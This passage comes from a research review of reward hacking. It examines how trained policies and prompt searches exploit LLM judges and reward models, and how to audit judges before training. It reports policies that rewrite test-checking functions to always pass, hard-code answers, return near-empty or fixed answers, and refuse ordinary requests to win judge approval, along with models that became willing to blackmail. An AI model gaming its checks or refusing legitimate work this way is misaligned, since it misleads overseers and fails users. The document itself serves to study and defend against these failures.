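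The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. The public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 uses GPT-4.1 to compare two answers instead of scoring one, and its questions come from a different source. The Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% but ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder technical questions, it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained on a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions, again with adversarial answers. The Qwen-based policies did not do as well.

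The two kinds of judge led to such different results because the reasoning judge had imitated the reference judge's reasoning, not because it agreed with the reference judge more closely. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, slightly below the 87.8 of the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which learned only from the final scores, reached 85.1, but policies trained on it did badly with the reference judge.

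A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges, by imitating the reference judge, learned its weaknesses along with its standards, so text that fooled them also fooled it. The non-reasoning judges had weaknesses that the reference judge did not share. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe the reasoning judges as more effective. They are more effective at training policies that score highly with gpt-oss-120b, but a policy that refuses to write an essay does not help a user who wants one. Policies learned to exploit both kinds of judge, but the reference judge's scores revealed this only for the non-reasoning judges.

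### A search that failed where training succeeded

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran a search on the evaluator before training against it, which nobody had done in the cases so far. They tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the finished answer.

The search was for a string of up to 100 tokens that would raise the reward model's score when added to flawed solutions to competition problems. It used the reward model's gradients, so it had more information than a prompt search gets. For the smallest model, Skywork-1.5B, the string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. For Skywork-7B, the best string raised it only from 0.29 to 0.35. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, adding 100 tokens lowered it from 0.66 to 0.44.

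Reinforcement learning against the Qwen model taught a policy to avoid errors by writing very little, with little substance, although a developer might have concluded that the model was safe to train on. Across the reward models, Tiwari and colleagues report policies with rewards above 0.9 that solved fewer than 4% of the problems. Accuracy stagnated rather than fell, so this is clearer evidence of unearned reward than of lost quality.

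The failed search doesn't show that search can't find the exploit. The Qwen model scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The search could add text but not remove the flawed steps, whereas the trained policy could leave them out. A search that could delete text, or a prompt asking for as few steps as possible, might have produced the same exploit.

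### Exploits found without training

The most extreme exploit found only by prompt optimization is a fixed answer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) returned the same irrelevant text to every question and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

The legal experiment by Elganayni and colleagues, which used ProTeGi, is a more typical prompt search. It used 60 exam questions to find faults in a prompt, 240 to choose between versions, and another 2,541 for the final test. The policies were two sizes of gpt-oss and two of Qwen3, and each wrote the edits to its own prompt. With the original prompt, the lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, scored the same policies between 1 and 6 points higher than the strict judge, DeepSeek-V3.

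After tuning a prompt on one judge, Elganayni and colleagues also had the other judge score its answers.

| Policy | Tuned on lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned on lenient, scored by strict | Tuned on strict, scored by strict | Tuned on strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
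| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

*Gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100. From Elganayni and colleagues.*

All sixteen gains are positive, but prompts tuned on the lenient judge transferred better. They raised the strict judge's scores by 6.7 points on average, while prompts tuned on the strict judge raised the lenient judge's scores by 3.1. For three of the four policies, the strict judge scored the prompt tuned on the lenient judge higher than the one tuned on the strict judge itself. This makes it even less likely that quirks of the lenient judge alone produced the gains.

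Elganayni and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's feedback focused on what answers should not have included, so the prompts optimized against it filled up with prohibitions. The lenient judge's feedback dealt more with omissions and led to flexible outlines that suit many kinds of question. Some of the strict judge's prompts also contained instructions that fit only one case. One covered how to treat general partnerships under a particular tax rule. Another ruled out two other named articles when a case points to defamation under Article 303 of the Swiss Criminal Code. Article 303 actually covers false accusation, so the search put a legal error into the prompt and still raised the score.

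The difference between the prompts is less clear. The strict judge's prompt for gpt-oss-120b is a general four-part outline, while the lenient judge's prompt for Qwen3-32B gives specific advice about notarial duties and about combining copyright with data protection law. The two judges also differ in size and developer, and each search ran only once. Two judges are too few to establish that leniency caused the difference, although Elganayni and colleagues recommend tuning on lenient judges for this reason.

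A search on the lowest of several judges' scores, with Qwen3-32B as the policy, gained only 0.8 points. Its prompt raised one judge's score by 1.0 but lowered the other's by 0.8. The prompt tuned on the lenient judge alone had already raised both judges' scores for the same policy by at least 3.5 points, so the combined search failed to find a prompt that both judges scored higher even though one existed. Its small gain therefore doesn't show that little real improvement was available once the judges had to agree.

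The experiment does not separate better legal work from judge gaming. The researchers checked quality only by reading the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains themselves. These questions were the most likely to have had unusually poor original answers, and the researchers knew which answers had scored higher. The new answers looked more thorough and legally plausible. In one case, the original prompt had kept the policy from the right answer by limiting which law it could apply. So some of the gain is probably real, but ten selected examples are not enough to tell how much.

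The judges may have missed that some answers were in the wrong language. LEXam, the set of exams, includes questions in English and German, and the original prompt told the model to answer in the language of the question. The prompt optimized for gpt-oss-20b with the lenient judge tells it to write in German. Scores improved for questions in both languages, so if the model followed this instruction, neither judge penalized German answers to English questions enough to cancel the gain. To measure true quality, lawyers would have to grade a random sample of old and new answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

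### Not found, or not tried

The table below includes two cases from earlier sections, Su's formatting exploit and the contract-review prompt reported by Wahi.

| Exploit | Study | Found by | What happened with the other approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-empty answers | Zhao and colleagues | Training | Hand-written replies worked; nobody tried prompt search |
| Misleading refusals | Liu, Yu and colleagues | Training | Not tried |
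| Invented context under headings | Su | Training | Reformatting reproduced about half of the gain |
| Very short solutions | Tiwari and colleagues | Training | A search that could only add text failed |
| One fixed answer | *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* | Search | Not tried |
| Longer, more structured legal answers | Elganayni and colleagues | Prompt search | Not tried |
| Standard contract terms | Wahi | Prompt search | Not tried |

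No row shows a prompt search failing to find an exploit that training found on the same evaluator, or the reverse. Only one row records a failure, and that search was not allowed to make the edit it needed. The closest result is the gap in reward that Biddulph and Carroll measured, but both methods found the planted exploit in that case.

A single failed attempt would be weak evidence that a method can't find an exploit. Su's exploit appeared in one of 16 training runs, and the policy that scored so well on Arena-Hard came from only one of three starting models. Someone who had tried just one of the other setups might have reported that training doesn't find the exploit.

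### What could make one method miss an exploit

Prompt search can find only exploits that a person or a model can put into words, but that limit doesn't explain the cases above. An instruction to reply with two words and stop is a very simple prompt, and Liu, Yu and colleagues described the misleading refusals in a short list. The published cases may be unrepresentative, though, because researchers report the exploits they can recognize and describe. They might never name one in which a policy gained its reward through hundreds of tiny shifts in wording.

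The model that writes the prompts may be unlikely to propose an exploit even if it is easy to state. ProTeGi's edits start from poor answers, so they tend to be advice on answering better, and all the legal prompts consist of such advice. A model prompted to fix faulty legal reasoning is unlikely to suggest giving no answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that suggestion, because an empty answer only has to appear by chance and earn a reward.

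The more answers a method samples, the rarer the exploits it can find. To have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in N answers, an exploit needs a probability of at least about 3/N. Zhao and colleagues' run produced about 120,000 answers, so an exploit with an initial probability of 1 in 40,000 would probably have appeared. Liu, Yu and colleagues' policies generated at least 700,000 answers in the first 700 steps, enough to reveal an exploit as rare as 1 in 240,000 with the same probability. In the legal experiment, each candidate prompt was scored on 960 answers, so the limit for each prompt was about 1 in 320.

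These limits make training's advantage look larger than it is, because a prompt can make a rare exploit common. Prompt search is limited by how many different instructions it tries, and six rounds of edits cover very few. But in training, an exploit that appears only once seldom makes much difference. It has to keep appearing, or simpler versions of it have to earn some reward first.

The sudden rise after 700 to 1,000 steps could be a late discovery, as Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret it, or the result of steady growth from a rare start. If an exploit starts in 1 of 10,000 answers and each training step raises its odds by 1%, it appears in 1.4% of answers after 500 steps, 10% after 700, half after about 925 and 94% after 1,200. Searching the answers from the first few hundred steps for the exploit could show which explanation is right.

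Drawing more samples doesn't always help best-of-n select an exploit. Suppose the policy answers some question with an empty phrase 0.1% of the time, and a yes-or-no judge accepts both that phrase and half of the ordinary answers. Best-of-n can only choose at random among the accepted answers, so it returns the phrase at most 0.2% of the time, however many answers it draws. A developer using best-of-n on Zhao and colleagues' judge might never have noticed the problem. Reinforcement learning could amplify the exploit because the same empty phrase earned a reward on most questions, while a correct answer has to change with every question. Whenever the judge accepted the phrase after rejecting ordinary answers, the update made the phrase more likely on other questions too.

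Prompt search might also miss an exploit that has to adapt to each question. The fixed answer and the empty replies need no adaptation. The misleading refusals did refer to the particular request, but a capable model can do that when instructed, just as it can restate the facts of a legal case. An exploit is harder to find with prompt search if, like selective agreement, it raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others, with no visible clue to which is which. None of the exploits in the table tests this, because each raised the score on most of the questions where the researchers tried it.

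## Does an exploit found at inference time predict what training will learn?

Suppose a developer runs a prompt search before training, and the highest-scoring prompt tells the policy to end every answer by claiming that the answer covers everything. The judge's scores rise, but human graders see no improvement. The developer has found an exploit without changing any weights and wants to know what reinforcement learning on the same judge would do.

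The search is good evidence that this exploit raises the judge's score, but what training learns also depends on the policy and the training settings. The policy might never learn the exploit, or might learn it only after a thousand steps. It might add the claim to one answer in ten or to all of them. It might also learn other exploits that the search missed.

### How often a rare exploit turns up

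Reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the policy has written it. Suppose the policy, under its ordinary instructions, uses the exploit in 1 of 10,000 answers, and each training step samples 1,024 answers. Each step then has a 1 − 0.9999^1024, or about 10%, chance of containing the exploit. Over 100 steps the policy writes 102,400 answers. About ten of them should contain the exploit, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 28,000. If the exploit starts at 1 in a million answers instead, the chance that it appears within 100 steps is about 10%.

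This calculation assumes that the exploit is equally likely on every question. Its average rate would be the same if it appeared in 1% of the answers to one question in a hundred and never elsewhere. With 16 questions per step and 64 answers to each, the chance of seeing it in a given step would then fall to about 7%, but a step that contained it would be more likely to contain it in several answers.

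A developer can learn little about this starting probability from a prompt search, because the instruction the search finds overrides it. With that instruction, 99% of answers may contain the exploit, whether the rate under the policy's ordinary instructions was 1 in 50 or 1 in a million. The search does identify which exploit to count, but the developer has to measure its ordinary rate by sampling the policy without the added instruction. If none of about 30,000 answers contained the exploit, the rate would be below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

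An exploit that appears once in training may not spread. GRPO, the algorithm used in several of the experiments below, samples a group of answers to the same question and measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above the group's average. Suppose 16 answers each earn 0 or 1, and one earns its point through the exploit. If the other 15 fail, that answer's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the update favours the exploit strongly. If eight of the others also succeed, the reward is only 0.9 above. If all of them succeed, the reward equals the average, and the update doesn't favour the exploit. The same exploit can therefore spread quickly on hard questions but hardly at all on easy ones.

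Even an ideal optimizer may not make a rare exploit common. Under the earlier reweighting formula with β = 0.1, the half-point bonus raised bullet points from 20% of answers to 97%, but it would raise an exploit found in 1 in 10,000 answers to only 1.5%. With β = 0.05, the same exploit would reach 69%. A prompt search could therefore measure the bonus perfectly and still leave the developer unsure which of these rates to expect from the trained policy.

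### Predicting the onset from other training runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before training started, when an exploit would emerge. They collected 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems under a flawed grading system. In 305 of the runs, the problem mentioned a function that would test the solution but did not show that function, and the model could pass by writing its own, easier version. In the other 20, the model could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the problem. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it solved the problem or used the loophole.

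A policy that used the loophole more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one that rarely used it. Onset also varied across runs from the same starting policy. Sampling more answers per problem could make onset earlier, which is consistent with the arithmetic above for a rare exploit. Putting the easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when the exploit has few correct answers to compete with.

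The most common cheat at the start of a run did not always stay the most common. Early in the hard-coding runs, most of the answers that passed only the visible examples were wrong programs that happened to get those examples right. Explicit hard-coding was much rarer at first, but it came to dominate.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack, that tracks how likely the policy is to give a correct answer, an exploit or anything else on each problem. It estimates the starting probabilities from the untrained policy, with 1,024 answers per problem in the main experiments. At each simulated step it draws answers at random and updates the probabilities S by a rule of the form

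S(next) ∝ a × S + b.

Here a strengthens or weakens the policy's existing tendencies, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the answers just sampled, including answers to other problems, so an exploit rewarded on one problem can spread to the rest. The simulator learns a and b from real training runs.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the median onset for eight training set-ups of the 4-billion-parameter model. They repeatedly split each set-up's ten real runs in half and compared the simulator's prediction for one half with the median onset of the other.

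| Training set-up | Error of the simulator | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Exploit-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Exploit-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 answers per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 answers per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
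| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

*Relative error in predicting the median onset, from Deng and colleagues. Set-ups use 16 answers per problem unless stated.*

The rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85 for the simulator and 0.67 for the real runs, so the simulator also better predicted which set-ups would go wrong soonest. This is a good result, but groups of five real runs are a weak comparison because their median is noisy, whereas the simulator's median comes from 100 simulated runs. The right-hand column is perhaps more useful as a measure of chance variation. Two sets of five runs with identical settings typically differed in onset by about a quarter.

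The zeros in the first row probably mean that the exploit never took over at the lower learning rate, because Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches onset. Without that row, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The rank correlation is also based on only eight set-ups.

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four hand-designed problem orders. In real training, exploitation began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones, and the policies solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. The researchers did not train on designs that the simulator had rated poorly, so the comparison can't separate the simulator's contribution from the designers'.

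SimHack doesn't predict what training will learn from inference-time evidence alone. Sampling the untrained policy gives it a starting point, but it needs earlier training runs on the same kind of problem to estimate how the exploit spreads. These runs can take little compute, as the ten on the small model took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs on the larger model took.

### How far the starting frequency helps

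*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by Jessica Li for the AI company Prime Intellect, gives more weight to the starting frequency. In its experiments, Llama 3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a hidden part of the reward favored one word that the prompt never mentioned. The favored word differed between runs.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
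|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

*From Prime Intellect.*

Rarer words took longer, and above 1% each doubling of the starting rate reduced the time by three to five steps. The rates below 1% are too uncertain to show a trend because they are based on one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. A single appearance is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

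Prime Intellect concludes that training can find any exploit, however rare, and that rarer ones just take longer. But the experiment did not test rare exploits. With 128 stories per step, even "Tuesday" should have appeared in about one step in six from the start. An exploit with a probability of 1 in a million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in the entire run. In practice, the number of answers sampled limits how rare an exploit can be and still be found.

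In another set of runs, the hidden word was always "silver" and the prompt always listed the same writing rules, such as using no commas. Only the scoring of those rules changed. The word took over after 77 steps when the policy could earn partial credit for seven rules and still had room to improve. It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the policy always satisfied, and 38 when the policy had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never did. The number of steps therefore varied by a factor of two, even though the word's starting frequency was the same and a prompt search would have found the same bonus for "silver" in every run.

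The two studies are compatible. Prime Intellect varied the starting rate about 500-fold while keeping the policy and task the same, and under those conditions the starting rate predicts the onset fairly well. Deng and colleagues compared policies and set-ups that also differed in other ways, and those differences could outweigh the starting rate.

Policies with similar starting rates of cheating can also reach different rates during training. *Countdown-Code*, the study with the arithmetic puzzles, trained eight publicly available models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. It then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. These models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several started to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed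 near zero. Their starting rates could still have differed, for example 1 in 1,000 for one model and 1 in a million for another, so starting frequency may still explain part of the difference.

The fine-tuning also affected which exploit the policy learned. Qwen2.5-7B copied the method in its training examples, rewriting the checking function so that it always passed. Qwen2.5-3B, which was given no such examples, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. A developer who had used prompt search to find one of these exploits, and then blocked it, might still have encountered the other in training.

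Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, argue that a policy trained on a proxy reward learns to predict what the proxy will accept before it visibly exploits the proxy. If so, even a very large sample from the untrained policy would miss this stage, because it develops only during training.

SimHack and *Countdown-Code* used loopholes in program tests, and Prime Intellect rewarded a word directly, so none of these exploits is a judge bias. A loophole gives full credit or none, whereas a judge's preference for length or confidence adds a little to the score of many answers. Training hardly has to search for longer answers, and the step at which half the answers have the feature is not a natural measure for length. For common biases like these, the feature's starting frequency probably matters less than how far the policy can increase it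 before the judge stops rewarding it.

### Do tests of a reward model carry over to training?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is also an inference-time test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such a score predicts results under best-of-n and under reinforcement learning. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones. The sixth uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model's scores differ less among right answers than between right and wrong ones.

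The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had one policy write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to select an answer. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. Scores on the rainbow-type questions, which come closest to a test for bias, were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures arbitrary preferences.

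The benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies than these did. Those high scorers had been built from a different model than the policy, or trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and reinforcement learning results badly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

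This difference makes sense because in best-of-16, a reward model ranks answers from a fixed policy, much as it does in the benchmark, while PPO keeps changing the answers that the reward model has to score. But these results measure how much training helps, not which exploits the policy learns. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so their results would not show a later decline from overoptimization, such as a policy that is good at step 500 but pads its answers badly by step 1,000.

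A benchmark score may still be related to bias. The two reward models in the earlier table of judge biases scored 84.1 and 72.8 on *RewardBench 2*, and irrelevant edits swayed the higher-scoring one about half as often. But this comparison covers only two models, and the test for irrelevant edits measures the bias directly.

### Prompts that change what training leaves behind

Inoculation prompting links a prompt's effect before training to the behaviour that remains afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of an unwanted behaviour, such as programs that hard-code the expected test result. They added an instruction asking for that behaviour to each training prompt, and removed the instruction after training. The resulting models hard-coded less than models trained on the same examples without the instruction. Their explanation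 is that the model learns to behave this way when asked, so training pushes it less towards learning the behaviour as a general habit.

They also tested whether instructions that evoke the behaviour more strongly before training give better protection. The correlation was 0.90 for relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for writing harassing replies, and 0.57 both for hard-coding by Mixtral and for agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic. These figures include neutral and unrelated instructions, which neither evoke the behaviour nor protect against it. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between relevant and irrelevant instructions, and the ranking among relevant instructions may be less reliable.

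There are exceptions in both directions. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen-2-7B hard-code, probably because it was a base model that did not follow instructions, but they still protected it. For sycophancy, three instructions evoked a lot of agreement but protected poorly. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to evoke harmful advice before training, perhaps because the untrained model refused to comply.

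Some of inoculation's protection may not come from evoking the behaviour. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke point out that inoculation also makes the training prompts differ from the test prompts. A model can learn to tie everything in the training data, good or bad, to the training prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated instructions protected much less than relevant ones in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

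Inoculation doesn't erase the behaviour. In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back in models trained on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), an inoculated GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to harmless-looking prompts unlike the training prompt.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) gives figures for newer models. Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned on hard-coded programs, using an inoculation prompt and some clean examples. Without a request to hard-code, the model did so 4.9% of the time, compared with 96.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the request restored, the rate was 75.6%, up from 31.5% with the same request before training. Fine-tuning had strengthened the behaviour but made it depend on the prompt. Sycophancy was again harder to prevent, with agreement with a user's wrong answer falling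 only from 29.8% to 17.7%.

These experiments all use supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own examples, so a prompt that elicits an exploit also makes it appear sooner in training. If the prompt raises the exploit's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, about 50 cases will appear in each step of 1,024 answers, instead of about one every ten steps. To avoid this, Wichers and colleagues suggest sampling the answers without the instruction and inserting it only for the update, but they did not test the method.

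Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests let it cheat, with or without a statement that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The policies learned to cheat in both cases, but only those trained without the statement became more willing to blackmail or frame people in unrelated scenarios. Jose and Stastny cite another group that found no measurable benefit from inoculation, and Africa and Holmes summarize the evidence on exploits in reinforcement learning as showing partial protection.

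Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model beforehand by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. In tests before reinforcement learning, the inoculation seemed to have worked, because the model described cheating favourably and defended this view when challenged. After reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for policies not trained on the documents. It was also quicker to learn to cheat. The tests had measured the model's stated views accurately enough, but those views poorly predicted the effects of further training.

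An optimized prompt that spells out an exploit could serve as an inoculation prompt, since the search selected it for producing the behaviour. None of these studies tried this. The weak results on sycophancy suggest that it would work less well for a judge bias such as flattery than inoculation did in the programming experiments.

### False alarms, misses and a useful audit

A prompt search raises a false alarm if it finds an exploit that the policy never learns in training. The exploit may be too rare under the ordinary instructions, or a strong KL penalty may keep it rare. Other ways to earn reward may be easier to learn, as when the word "silver" spread more slowly while the policy was still improving at the task. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, some forms of sycophancy became less common as optimization continued. The exploit may also be a real improvement that the developer mistook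 for a trick.

A miss is an exploit that a model learns in training but the search did not find, such as one that raises the judge's score on only some questions. Fixing every exploit a search finds doesn't show that none remain. No method in SocioHack rediscovered more than 62% of the known loopholes in any of the three sets. None of the studies here measured how often prompt searches on a judge raise false alarms or miss exploits.

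A developer can reduce both kinds of error by running the search with several seeds. If one run has a 30% chance of finding some exploit, five runs will all miss it 17% of the time, and nine runs 4%. An exploit that turns up in several independent runs is also easier to tell from a lucky phrase.

The starting model should not already use the exploit, because then the search has nothing to add, as Biddulph and Carroll found with Word Chain. A developer with no other model can instead tell the policy to leave out a feature it normally uses, such as headings, and check whether the judge's score falls by more than the quality does. This test would reveal a formatting bias that the policy already exploits in full.

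The audit also has to use the judge that will supply the training reward, with the same prompt, rubric and settings. Some optimized prompts raise scores from other judges too, so an audit on a substitute can find shared weaknesses. But Su's exploit arose with a particular long grading prompt, and Malik and colleagues' results depended on the match between reward model and policy. A search on a substitute could therefore miss the flaw that training would exploit and find others that the training judge does not have.

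Finally, someone or something other than the judge has to measure quality. For questions with known answers, an exact check may be enough. For open questions, qualified people can compare a random sample of answers blind, a step the legal experiment lacked. With 100 such comparisons, the margin of error on the share that favours the new answers is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. A second language model is cheaper, but its approval alone would not be enough, because gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to policies that refused ordinary requests.
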